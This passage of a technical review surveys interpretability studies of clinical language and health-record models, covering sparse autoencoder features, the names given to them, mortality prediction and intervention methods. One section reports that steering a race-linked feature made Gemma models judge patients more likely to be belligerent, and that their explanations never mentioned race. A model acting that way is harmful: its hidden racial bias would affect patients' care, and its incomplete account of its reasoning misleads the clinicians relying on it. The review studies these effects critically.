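The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on activations, not on weights as in an L1 probe, so it limits how many features are active for one input. It also shrinks the activations of the features that remain active. If an activation of c would give the best reconstruction and the feature's direction has length 1, the loss is lowest at c − α/2. With α = 0.4, an activation of 2.0 becomes 1.8, and anything below 0.2 becomes zero.

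TopK, a newer rule, keeps the K highest scores and discards the rest. This avoids shrinking the scores, but it sets the same limit on active features for a one-line note as for a complicated one. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each feature and leaves scores above it unchanged, so the number of active features can vary.

A toy example shows what an SAE can gain and lose. A layer has two neurons, A and B, and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for shock, (0.6, 0.8) for kidney failure and (−0.6, 0.8) for dental examination. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and K is 1.

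- A note about kidney failure produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). The scores are 1.2 for shock, 2.0 for kidney failure and 0.56 for dental examination. The SAE keeps only kidney failure and reconstructs the vector exactly.
- A note about shock produces (2, 0). The SAE keeps only shock, again with no error.
- A note about a patient with both conditions produces (2.2, 1.6). Kidney failure scores 2.6 and shock 2.2, so the SAE drops shock.

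Neuron A is active in all three notes, but the kidney-failure feature is inactive in the note about shock alone. In the third note, the reconstruction error is only 9% of the squared length of the activation vector, yet a researcher looking at the features would conclude that the patient wasn't in shock. A good average reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features include the information a study needs. If the features omitted a signal for mortality, a probe on the original activations could find it but a search through the features could not.

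The example also shows that a study that finds a feature for some condition has not found a neuron for it. Neurons are part of the model, and a feature is a direction across many of them that a particular SAE learns. An SAE with a different dictionary size or sparsity rule would learn different features, and even retraining it on the same data can change them.

### From a feature to a name

To name an SAE feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 20 cases with high activation and 20 with little or none, and asked for one sentence about what set the first group apart. Without the second group, the description might only capture something common to every patient in the study. They then had the model sort new, shuffled cases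 into active and inactive using only the description.

The same evidence can support several names for a feature. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One doctor might call it myocardial infarction and another unstable angina, which, unlike infarction, involves no death of heart muscle.

A feature name based on one kind of text can also be badly wrong for another. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used public SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. One feature had the public description "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it responded to mentions of replacing heart valves and tubes. Another, supposedly about building highways, responded to terms for blood flow such as "bypass". Anyone who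 kept the old names and found that "vehicle maintenance" predicted death would probably have dismissed the result as noise. Ahsan and Wallace renamed the features using clinical notes.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, measured how well such descriptions predict a feature's activation on new text. They trained SAEs on medical literature and questions about it, not on patient notes. They call the SAE's units "neurons", but this report calls them features. The SAE in their main test had 3,072 features, of which 64 could be active for any one text.

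A language model described each feature from the five passages and five questions that activated it most, plus two passages that didn't activate it. The model then read the description and a new text, and estimated the probability that the feature was active in that text. The test used up to three texts per feature in which it was among the 20 strongest features, and up to three in which it was inactive. The average correlation (zero is chance) between the estimates and whether the feature was active was 0.44 on new text from the same collection and 0.23 to 0.33 on five other collections.

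These descriptions are informative, but they leave much of a feature's behaviour unexplained. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because it left out texts in which the feature was active but ranked below 20th. A list of the words most typical of the activating texts did about as well as the written descriptions (0.44 on the same collection and 0.24 to 0.31 elsewhere), so the descriptions may convey little more than a topic.

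Five medical experts did much better, with their average judgement right for 27 of 30 passages (AUROC 0.92). But the features came from the 60 with the best-scoring descriptions, so this result applies to the best descriptions rather than typical ones.

A feature's name can be misleading. In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" activated a feature named "pandemic impact", which probably responds to impacts more generally.

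The other example was a question about laboratory monitoring for newborns who take retinoids. One relevant passage recommended blood lipid and liver function tests every three months but didn't use the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". The features named "laboratory" and "surveillance" both had zero activation. Under TopK, a zero may mean only that a feature narrowly missed the top 64. Still, the same could easily happen with a note that reads "creatinine 3.1, no urine overnight" without mentioning kidney failure.

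### Features that separate diagnoses

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* looks for features that correspond to broad disease groups in eleven open models (five Qwen and six Gemma) with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It uses 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, each labeled with the ICD-9 chapter of its primary diagnosis code. ICD-9 is a coding system whose 17 disease chapters mostly follow organ systems, such as the circulatory or respiratory system.

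The researchers averaged the activations over each note and passed the average through an SAE. They used half of the notes to choose features and the other half to measure AUROC for one chapter against all others. At the best layer, the best single feature reached 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A probe on all of the layer's activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. In the best cases, one feature separates one chapter from the rest nearly as well as the whole layer does. The AUROC differed by less than 0.01 between the two halves, so luck in choosing the feature explains very little of this result.

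Averaging before the SAE suits this task because the main diagnosis affects the wording of the whole note. It would suit a search for mortality features less well, because a single line such as "family has chosen comfort care" contributes little to an average over a thousand tokens, and the sparsity rule might remove its features.

The summaries also kept all their sections, including "Discharge Diagnosis", so a feature could score well by responding to the name of the disease. To check this, the researchers took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other kinds of text. In the Qwen models, 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", 0.3 to 0.6 on notes from a neighbouring chapter, and almost none on sentences about sport or food.

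The paper concludes that the features respond to the clinical narrative rather than to isolated terms. The result for neighbouring chapters supports this to some extent, since those notes have the same style and a similar length. The result for bare diagnoses is harder to interpret, because a three-word label differs from a full note in length and format as well as content. The baseline of ten active features on full notes also isn't an independent measurement, because it follows from how the researchers chose the features. Deleting the diagnosis section and measuring the AUROC again would be a more direct test.

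More importantly, the labels are diagnoses, not outcomes. A chapter records what kind of disease brought the patient to hospital, so stable angina and cardiogenic shock both belong to the circulatory chapter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have circulatory disease and 6 of them die, compared with 18 of the other 900. The death rate is three times as high in the circulatory group, but a feature that identified those patients perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.58 for death, and it would not distinguish those who die from those who survive within the chapter.

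To test whether the results extend beyond discharge summaries, the researchers applied the same Qwen models to text from patients' questions without refitting anything. Here they used one direction per chapter, which combines many features, rather than the best single feature. They measured retention, the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that survived the change of text:

| Model | AUROC, discharge summaries | AUROC, patients' questions | Retention |
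|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.868 | 0.815 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.845 | 0.756 | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.823 | 0.709 | 65% |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.691 | 0.646 | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.792 | 0.630 | 45% |

Transfer was good in the best model and poor in others. Retention can make a model look better than it is if it performed poorly to begin with. II-Medical-8B, a Qwen model with extra medical training, retained 76%, but its AUROC on patients' questions was only 0.646.

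The researchers also tested whether adding these directions changes the models' output. For each chapter, they took the difference between the average feature activations inside and outside the chapter and used the decoder to convert it back into the model's activations. They added the result at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt with 17 lettered chapters. This raised the average probability of the correct letter by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models and by 0.1 to 1.9 points in the Gemma models. For two of the Gemma models, the confidence interval included zero.

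Random directions of the same size served as a control. In the Qwen models, the chapter direction did 3 to 9 points better than a random one. Some of the Gemma comparisons overstate the chapter direction's effect. In the pretrained Gemma-3-27B, it did 3.3 points better than random directions, but nearly all of that gap arose because the random directions lowered the probability of the correct letter.

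The prompt, as printed in the paper, pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong code ranges, which may have affected these probabilities. For example, it lists sense organs under 390–459, the ICD-9 range for circulatory disease.

The intervention added the direction for the correct chapter, so it in effect supplied the answer. The result shows that later layers can respond to that direction, but it does not show that the model relies on the single feature with the best AUROC. The effect also depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, raising the setting from weakest to strongest changed the probability by 0.283 at some layers and by only 0.022 at others, though the chapters were about equally easy to separate at both. A feature's AUROC is therefore a poor guide to whether changing that feature will change the model's answer.

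### Features that predict later diagnoses

Holland and colleagues address outcomes more directly, because they tested features against events that happened after the text was written. They studied 14,652 patients at Stanford who had abdominal CT scans. For each scan, they used the images, the radiologist's written findings and the patient's laboratory results, with a separate model and SAE for each type of data.

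Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose text model, turned each report into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The SAE used TopK with K = 40 and a "Matryoshka" loss, which trains the first 128 features to reconstruct the vector as well as they can on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to 8,192. This pushes broad concepts into the early features and finer distinctions into the later ones, whereas an ordinary TopK SAE tends to split broad concepts into narrow ones.

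The outcomes were 141 diseases and procedures, including sepsis, heart failure, liver cancer and the start of dialysis. A patient counted as a case if the first diagnosis code for the outcome appeared one to four years after the scan. Controls had at least four years of follow-up and never received the code. Holland and colleagues excluded patients who had the diagnosis before the scan. They chose the outcomes from 1,278 candidates mainly because their models predicted them best, so the results don't show how well features predict outcomes in general.

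They fitted a separate logistic regression for each of the 604,185 pairs of feature and outcome. After a Bonferroni correction, which required p ≤ 0.0000000828, 397 of the 4,285 features were associated with a higher risk of at least one outcome. The results differed greatly between types of data:

| Source of the features | Features | Pairs tested | Significant associations | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
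| Radiology reports | 3,315 | 467,415 | 858 | 0.18% |
| Images | 343 | 48,363 | 2,251 | 4.65% |
| Laboratory results | 627 | 88,407 | 1,354 | 1.53% |

The reports provided 77% of the features but only 19% of the associations. Text may still carry no less information about outcomes. The report features are more specific, so many are probably active in few patients, which makes an association harder to detect. The measure also makes rare features look weak, because each odds ratio describes an increase of one standard deviation in activation. If a feature is on in 1% of patients and off in the rest, turning it on is a change of about ten standard deviations. An odds ratio of 1.2 per standard deviation would then mean roughly six times the odds of the outcome for those patients.

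Reports don't record everything a scan shows. Nearly half of the imaging features with an association corresponded to findings that the reports didn't consistently mention. A model trained only on text can't represent a finding that nobody wrote down, unless other words in the report suggest it.

One of the clearest report features, R85, responds to descriptions of cirrhosis and varices (swollen veins caused by high pressure in the liver's blood supply). It was associated with 39 of the 141 outcomes. For primary liver cancer, its odds ratio was 2.45 in the original patients, 2.55 in other Stanford patients, 1.73 at a community hospital, and 1.64 at four Mayo Clinic hospitals in other states. The researchers didn't retrain the SAE or adjust the feature for any of these groups.

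Across reports, images and laboratory data combined, 69% of the associations held in the other Stanford patients and 74% at the community hospital. At Mayo, where laboratory data were too sparse to use, 55% of the associations for reports and images held. The average for reports alone was apparently much lower. Holland and colleagues compare two report features with an average of 33.8% at Mayo, which would correspond to exactly 290 of the 858 report associations. For a metastatic cancer feature, 81% of the associations held at the community hospital and none at Mayo. The researchers suspect differences in how the hospitals code diagnoses.

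They then adjusted the associations for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking and alcohol, and for up to ten related features from the other types of data. This is similar to testing whether a neuron adds information beyond known facts. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (27%) remained in the original patients. R85 kept six of its nine associations with liver outcomes, including liver cancer, while a feature for calcium in the coronary arteries or heart valves lost 32 of its 38 associations. After adjustment, a group of report features for hardened arteries was no longer associated with dementia (the odds ratio fell from 1.61 to 0.93), but the equivalent group of image features still was (the odds ratio fell from 2.28 to 1.41).

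Some of these "future" diseases were probably present at the time of the scan. R85 predicted a later code for portal hypertension, but portal hypertension causes varices, so the feature may have identified patients who already had the disease but hadn't yet been given the code. Holland and colleagues acknowledge this general problem. They also treated each scan as independent even though the 20,391 scans came from only 14,652 patients, which makes the p-values too small. The replications reduce this concern but don't remove it, because those groups also included repeat scans.

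This is good evidence that a general-purpose text model can represent findings in clinical text associated with later disease. But the features come from the model's final summary of a report. The outcomes are also diagnosis codes that appear years later, whereas death in hospital or ICU transfer may follow a note within hours.

### A feature that predicts race

Ahsan and Wallace studied race rather than an outcome, but their experiments show how a feature can predict a label through many different parts of a note. They selected adults in MIMIC-III who identified as Black or white and took one discharge summary for each. For every feature in a middle layer of two Gemma 2 models, they kept the highest activation across the note. They then used an L1 probe to find features that predicted race. In each model, the feature with the largest weight responded to terms for African-American identity.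 That feature alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.72 in the 9-billion-parameter model.

Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race, which Ahsan and Wallace take as a sign that the task involves more than finding explicit mentions. But a few explicit mentions can produce a high AUROC if the group is small. If 10% of the patients were Black and every note that stated race belonged to a Black patient, 43% of Black patients' notes would state their race. A feature that responded only to those statements would have an AUROC of about 0.72. If half the patients were Black, its AUROC would be only about 0.54. Measuring the AUROC on notes that don't mention race would show whether the feature detects more than explicit mentions.

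A mortality feature could mislead researchers in the same way. If 4% of patients die and the phrase "comfort measures only" appears in half of their notes but in no survivor's note, a feature for that phrase would have an AUROC of 0.75 despite being active in only 2% of notes.

The passages that activated the race features most strongly included indirect cues. Some were about conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others were about cocaine use, gunshot wounds, prison or a fight with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Strongly activating passages show what a feature can respond to, but not how much each kind of passage contributes to the feature's AUROC.

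To test whether the feature affects the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace increased its activation while the models read summaries of 500 hospital stays. They asked each model to state the patient's race and then judge whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

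These results are disturbing, but the size of the effects depends on the set-up. The researchers used other patients to choose an intervention strength that gave a high rate of "yes" answers in fluent text, so they tuned it towards a large effect. Increasing features for white identity changed the rate by −1 and 9 points, but the comparison isn't exact because those features came from later layers and the strength was very different in the larger model. The models also had to write the patient's race before answering, and those words may have caused part of the effect.

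Ahsan and Wallace then tested whether zeroing the feature would reduce bias. In the easier task, the models invented short descriptions of patients with a given condition, and most of the invented patients were Black. Zeroing the feature reduced their share more than an instruction to avoid stereotypes did:

| Condition | Share of Black patients, no change | With the instruction | With the feature at zero |
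|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The method largely failed on more realistic tasks. The researchers wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical patient summaries and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also asked whether patients in short cases should receive pain medication. In all five combinations of model and task, the stated race changed the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

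This time they zeroed every feature they could link to race or ethnicity, seven in one model and nine in the other. The bias did not change in three of the five combinations. It fell by 0.05 from 0.51 for fibroids, and by 0.03 from 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Zeroing the features in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five combinations, but overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

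Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be more spread out and mixed with clinical concepts when a model reads a detailed note. Earlier layers may also have already copied the information into features that nobody labelled as racial, or into the part of the activations that the SAE can't reconstruct. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If clinical concepts carry some of the information about race, removing it would mean changing features the model needs for the diagnosis.

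## Evidence from models of structured hospital records

Hospitals also store each admission as a list of coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and some foundation models take these lists as input instead of notes. Researchers have compared the internal activations of such models with patient deaths. Their tests use SAE features or all of a layer's activations together, so they don't show whether a single neuron tracks death. But they test the link to outcomes more directly than most of the work on text.

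Some of this evidence carries over to models of notes. Many record models are transformers with the same kinds of layers as NYUTron and Lang1, and late events, rare deaths and unstable features cause problems with either kind of input. But the inputs are very different. A high troponin result always has the same code in a structured record, while a note might read "trop up", "troponin negative" or "repeat trop if pain recurs". A text model has to infer whether a condition is present, ruled out or copied from last week's note, and a record model doesn't. Structured records also contain a clinician's opinion of the prognosis only indirectly, through orders. Clean features for physiology in a record model are therefore weak evidence that a text model has them.

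### From single codes to combinations

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath studied FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters, about 13% the size of NYUTron. Each event in a patient's record is one token that combines the type of event with its level. For example, "LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5" is a troponin result in the highest fifth. The model learns to predict the next event and when it will occur.

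The researchers trained SAEs at ten points in the network: the input, the output of each of the eight layers, and the final normalised output. At each point, the SAE rewrote a vector of 384 numbers using 3,072 features, of which 16 could be active at once. They used two datasets, MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, a set of 19,000 mostly outpatient records. In INSPECT, the features became much broader with depth:

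| | Input | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active for only one type of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category of event | 85.3% | 4.4% |

The result for the input is almost inevitable because attention has not yet mixed information between events, so each token's vector depends on little besides the token itself. INSPECT has 220 token types, so the SAE has about 14 features available for each.

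By layer 6, the vector at a normal sodium result may also reflect a high troponin result from an hour earlier. A feature that is active for 30 types of token might therefore represent one condition that persists through the stay or respond to a mixture of unrelated events. Counting tokens can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Sainsbury and colleagues found that 92% of layer-6 features had more than half of their activations in one category, but the categories are as broad as "laboratory result" and "medication".

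They also describe layer 6 as the point where information is most spread out, because the SAE reconstructed it least accurately. This holds for INSPECT, where the SAE explained 84.8% of the variance at layer 6 and 86.0% at the end. In MIMIC-IV, however, the SAE explained less of the variance at the end (88.4%) than at layer 6 (89.5%).

The troponin and white-cell feature was the strongest single predictor of death in MIMIC-IV. The high-troponin token accounts for only 30% of its activations, so the name leaves out much of what the feature responds to. Another feature combined benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which staff use to sedate patients on a ventilator. It could predict death simply because ventilated patients die more often, as in the earlier example of the ventilation neuron.

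### The whole stay and the first 48 hours

Sainsbury and colleagues averaged the activations over each patient's events and fitted logistic probes to predict death. One probe used the SAE features from layer 6, and another used the layer's full 384-entry vector, which the paper calls the dense representation. A third classifier used only counts of each event type. They ran all three on complete records and on early observation windows, which they call leakage-safe. For eICU, they applied FlatASCEND without further training but trained a new SAE on its activations.

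| Data | Events included | SAE features | Dense layer | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV | Whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT | Whole record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | First year, for death within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

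With complete records, the SAE features had the highest AUROC in all three datasets. With early windows, they did slightly worse than the dense layer in eICU and much worse in MIMIC-IV and INSPECT. In those two datasets they also did worse than event counts, so the SAE had discarded information about risk that was available without any model.

Averaging over a record may explain why SAE features pick up late events so well. Suppose an event occurs once in every patient who dies and never in survivors, and a feature has an activation of 10 at that event and zero at all others. In a record of 500 events, the feature's mean is 0.02 for patients who die and zero for survivors, so its AUROC is 1.0. Suppose an entry in the dense vector also rises by 10 at that event but varies with everything else in the record, so its mean has a standard deviation of 0.1 across patients. The event raises that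 mean by only 0.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. A probe that combines all 384 entries can recover more of the signal, which the SAE has already isolated in a single feature.

The event could be an order for comfort care, or even the death itself, since FlatASCEND's records contain a token for death. Sainsbury and colleagues say they removed this token from the event counts, but they don't mention removing it from the sequences used for the other two columns. If it remained in those sequences, a feature for that token could account for most of the 0.998.

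Early windows exclude most of these late events, so predictions have to rely on many weaker signs, such as slightly low blood pressure or rising creatinine. An SAE that keeps only 16 features per event may lose some of these signs, while the dense vector keeps them all. This plausibly explains the reversal, but the study didn't test it by raising the number of active features in the early windows.

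The researchers did raise that number for the complete INSPECT records, from 16 to 128. The AUROC for death rose from 0.929 to 0.960, but predictions of length of stay got worse, with R² (the share of variance explained) falling from 0.133 to −0.152. The researchers suggest that sparse features suit discrete events such as death, while dense vectors suit continuous quantities. But the complete records extend to the outcome, so the higher AUROC may only mean that more features captured late events. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the average length of stay for everyone, which suggests overfitting rather than a loss of information.

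The size of the reversal is uncertain in two of the datasets. In eICU, the 95% confidence intervals for the SAE (0.843 to 0.903) and the dense layer (0.857 to 0.903) overlap almost completely. The INSPECT comparison includes only 41 deaths. The gap in MIMIC-IV is the most convincing, although the paper gives no confidence intervals for it.

The 48-hour window may also leak some information about the outcome. Sainsbury and colleagues don't mention excluding patients who died or went home within 48 hours, and for those patients the window contains the whole stay. This could matter most in MIMIC-IV, where most of their 425,000 admissions are probably ordinary hospital admissions, which are often short. They classify it as intensive-care data, but the admissions they used are more than four times the number of ICU stays in the database. A stricter test would include only patients still in hospital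 at hour 48 and predict which of them died later.

The dense result is more relevant to the question of neurons because its 384 entries are native units of the model. Together they predict death with an AUROC of 0.880 to 0.914 in the 48-hour tests. The study doesn't report how well each entry predicts death alone. The same data could be used to test this, with one AUROC per entry and a held-out group of patients.

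### Whether a mortality feature survives retraining

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs on INSPECT with three seeds and paired the features whose directions were most alike. The share of features that had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in every pair of runs was 42% at the input, 21% at layer 6 and 20% at the final output. The threshold is fairly lenient, since two directions 45 degrees apart would pass it.

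The match rate can be low even when the model's information about risk is stable, because only the SAE changed between runs. One run might produce a feature that combines high troponin with a raised white cell count. Another might produce one feature that combines high troponin with kidney failure and a second that combines a raised white cell count with antibiotics. Both sets of features could reconstruct the activations equally well and give probes the same AUROC. But the strongest "mortality feature" would have a different name in each run, and a doctor would draw different conclusions from each name about what the model had learned.

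The troponin feature comes from MIMIC-IV, while the seed test used INSPECT, so nobody knows whether it would reappear with a different seed. Features strongly linked to death might be more stable than average. Before naming such a feature, researchers should train several SAEs, find the best predictor of death in each, and check whether these features are active in the same patients.

Native neurons have a practical advantage here because they stay the same no matter how many SAEs anyone trains on the finished model. Fine-tuning the model can still change what a neuron responds to, and retraining it could too.

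### 385 features associated with death

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, by Yeo, Kang and colleagues, found many more features linked to death. The study's main example is a small transformer that reads 135 clinical variables from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay. The researchers trained it to predict death in hospital, so it isn't a foundation model, and its activations should contain information about death, much as those of a fine-tuned text model would.

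The researchers designed their SAE so that each feature involves only a few variables and up to four periods of time, which they call islands. The weight of an island at hour t is

g(t) = exp[−(t − μ)² / (2σ²)]

where μ is its centre and σ its width. An island centred on hour 30 with a width of 4 hours has a weight of 1 at hour 30, 0.61 at hour 34 and 0.14 at hour 38. A feature for kidney failure might combine creatinine, urea and urine output over such a period. This makes features easier to read than a list of tokens, but it also forces each one to look like a compact clinical episode.

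Of the 1,280 features, 479 were active in more than 1% of stays. For each of these, Yeo and colleagues compared the odds of death between patients in whom the feature was active and the rest. They counted an association as significant if the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio excluded 1. This gave the 385 associations mentioned earlier, 223 of them with a higher risk of death.

The number of false positives is probably smaller than the 24 or so expected if no feature were related to death. Only 94 features failed the test, and about 95% of unrelated features should fail, so there can't be many more than 99 unrelated features. About five of those would pass by chance, so chance explains very few of the 385 features that passed.

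Most of the associations could still be weak. The MIMIC-III cohort has 28,626 stays, of which 14.1% ended in death. If the test used all of them, a feature active in 10% of patients would reach significance with an odds ratio of only about 1.12, or a death rate of 15.4% in those patients and 14.0% in the others. The associations also overlap. On average, each of the 479 features has a correlation above 0.5 with six or seven (1.4%) of the others.

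Severity of illness probably explains much of the rest. The features that Yeo and colleagues describe in detail are close to a list of what doctors check to judge how sick someone is:

| Higher risk | Odds ratio | Lower risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate while on drugs to raise blood pressure | 6.63 | Stable acid–base balance | 0.14 |
| Severe metabolic acidosis | 5.50 | Stable blood pressure | 0.14 |
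| Kidney injury with low urine output | 5.09 | Ventilation with adequate oxygen levels | 0.16 |
| Ventilation with respiratory failure | 4.85 | Normal temperature | 0.19 |

These odds ratios are not adjusted for severity, so a feature could easily have a large odds ratio while adding no information to a severity score. The ventilation neuron, for example, had a large odds ratio but added nothing to ventilation status. Applying the test of added information to the 385 features, with age and a severity score in the comparison model, would show how many add nothing beyond those two variables.

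How often staff took measurements may also explain some associations. The SAE calculates a feature's activation only from cells of the record that contain a measurement, so frequent readings give a feature more chances to be active. One of the lower-risk features depends on frequent, normal blood pressure readings over the full 48 hours. A patient who died at hour 20 couldn't have those readings, and one checked less often might not have enough.

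Treatment is another likely explanation. *INTERVenE* (2026) used a sparse transcoder (a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation of an MLP) to estimate how much each item in a patient's record raised or lowered a model's predicted risk of death, averaged over 300 test patients. The model predicts medical events over short horizons from structured records. Very low albumin, a blood protein, raised the prediction most, and long-acting insulin injected under the skin was among the items that lowered it. Staff tend to give the sickest patients insulin through a drip and use injections once patients are stable, so the injections may be a sign of recovery and probably did not protect these patients.

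Yeo and colleagues asked four experienced clinicians to rate the names of 30 features, and the average scores ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. They saw the odds ratios and example patients behind each name, so the clinicians were judging whether the name was reasonable rather than predicting what the feature would do. They objected most to names that specified a cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables couldn't distinguish one kind of shock from another.

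The names were also more reproducible than the features' behaviour. When the researchers repeated the training with different seeds, 77% of matched pairs of features shared at least two of their three main variables, but the average correlation between their activations across patients was only 0.41, compared with 0.09 for random pairs. For pairs from different types of model, the correlation fell to 0.11–0.25, even though 78% to 88% still shared two variables. Two features could both fit the name "kidney injury with low urine output" but be strongly active in largely different patients.

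The matching method favours pairs with similar variables, so the method itself produces some of the overlap in variables. The 77% also can't be compared directly with FlatASCEND's 21%, because each feature here has weight on only a few named variables, while FlatASCEND's features are directions in a 384-dimensional space.

### When most neighbours survive

The studies so far tested whether particular features predict death. *MiGHT-EHR* (Rayas, Wang and Turaga, 2026) instead tested whether patients with the same outcome have similar activations overall. The model it studied represents patients, visits, diagnoses, procedures and drugs as a connected graph. For each hospital visit, the researchers found the ten visits with the most similar activations and calculated the share of those with the same outcome as the original visit, a measure called neighbourhood purity.

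In MIMIC-IV, the purity for mortality was between 0.966 and 0.969 at all four stages of the network. That sounds like almost perfect clustering, but only about 1.6% of the test visits had death as the outcome. If the neighbours were random, the expected purity would be

0.984² + 0.016² = 0.969

because two random visits nearly always share the outcome "survived". The measured values are no higher than this. Rayas and colleagues acknowledge that the death rate accounts for the mortality figure, although the heading above it still describes the neighbourhoods as organised by outcome.

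Purity would barely change even if patients who died formed clusters. Suppose 30% of the neighbours of each patient who died had also died, almost 19 times the overall rate. If every visit appears equally often as a neighbour, average purity would rise only from 0.969 to 0.978. The share of deaths among the neighbours of patients who died would be a more useful measure, because it would rise from 1.6% to 30% in this example.

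The activations contained some information about death that the purity score didn't reflect. The AUROC of a linear probe for mortality rose from 0.625 at the input to 0.747 at the last stage. The rise is unsurprising because the researchers trained the model on mortality and three other tasks, but it confirms that a flat purity score can't show whether a layer has information about a rare outcome.

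The paper's main text instead uses MIMIC-III, where purity for mortality reached 0.924 in the last layer. Random neighbours would also give 0.924 if about 4% of patients died. Rayas and colleagues therefore rely on the increase in purity with depth. This is a better argument because random neighbours would give the same purity at every layer.

The same problem affects simple accuracy for neurons. If researchers treat a neuron's activity as a prediction of death, a neuron that is never active is 98.4% accurate in a dataset where 1.6% of patients die, but its AUROC is 0.5.

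### Syndrome features and activation patching

A model might represent a patient's condition in terms of syndromes, which are groups of signs that tend to occur together. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looked for syndromes in a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV event records. The researchers used a language model to describe the sparse autoencoder's features. They report that some single features are candidate matches for known syndromes, and that the features as a whole divide medicine differently from the ICD diagnosis codes.

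Knauer and Rodner compared the neurons in TabPFN with ICD codes. A search of this kind would miss a neuron that tracks a clinically sensible group of patients with no code of its own. Features for such groups are also harder to name, because there is no existing label to check them against.

The researchers then used activation patching to test whether features in earlier layers contribute to syndrome features in later ones. This method replaces an activation in one run of a model with a value from another run, then recomputes the remaining layers. In an invented example, record A contains signs of infection and low blood pressure, and record B doesn't. A researcher runs the model on B, inserts the low-blood-pressure feature's activation from A, and checks whether a sepsis feature in a later layer becomes more active. If it does, the low-blood-pressure feature can influence the sepsis feature.

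The study used this to test pairs of source and target features for what it calls interventional consistency, and found measurable downstream effects. Its other test, external validity, checked whether the features' activations matched held-out groups of ICD diagnoses.

Agreement with diagnoses is evidence that a feature is named correctly. Patching shows only that one part of the network can affect another, so a pair of features could pass the patching test even if both were misnamed. A good control would patch unrelated source features of similar strength, since a large enough change to almost any activation may have some effect on later layers.

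Neither test shows a link to patient outcomes, because the labels are again diagnoses. To connect the circuit to death, researchers would have to measure how patching the syndrome feature changes the model's predicted risk, then compare those changes with the outcomes of patients who had the same diagnosis.

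## What changes when neurons or features are altered

A neuron's activation can predict death well without affecting the model's estimate of a patient's risk. Researchers have three main ways of changing the activation to test whether it affects the estimate. Suppose a fine-tuned model predicts a 40% risk of death from a note about a patient in shock, and one neuron has a high activation throughout the note.

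- *Ablation* removes the activation. If the predicted risk falls to 25%, the model needed something that this neuron supplied.
- *Activation patching* replaces the activation with the neuron's value from another note, perhaps one that is identical except for a normal blood pressure. If the risk falls, the difference in blood pressure reaches the prediction partly through this neuron.
- *Steering* pushes the activation up or down by a chosen amount. If raising it in a stable patient's note increases the predicted risk, later layers can respond to it. They may never receive such a high value from a real note, so this doesn't show that they normally do.

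All of these experiments test the model's prediction, so none can show why a patient died. For example, zeroing a neuron that responds to low blood pressure may lower the predicted risk, but it doesn't change the patient's condition.

### What to put in place of the activation

Replacing a neuron's activation with zero is the simplest option, but it can make the neuron look more informative than it is. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 5.0 in every note, slightly more in patients who die, and the model adds 0.4 times this value to the log-odds of death. Zeroing the neuron lowers the log-odds by about 2, which reduces a predicted risk of 10% to about 1.5%. The log-odds fall by nearly the same amount for every patient, so their ranking hardly changes. Replacing the activation with its average over all notes would keep the predicted risk close to 10%.

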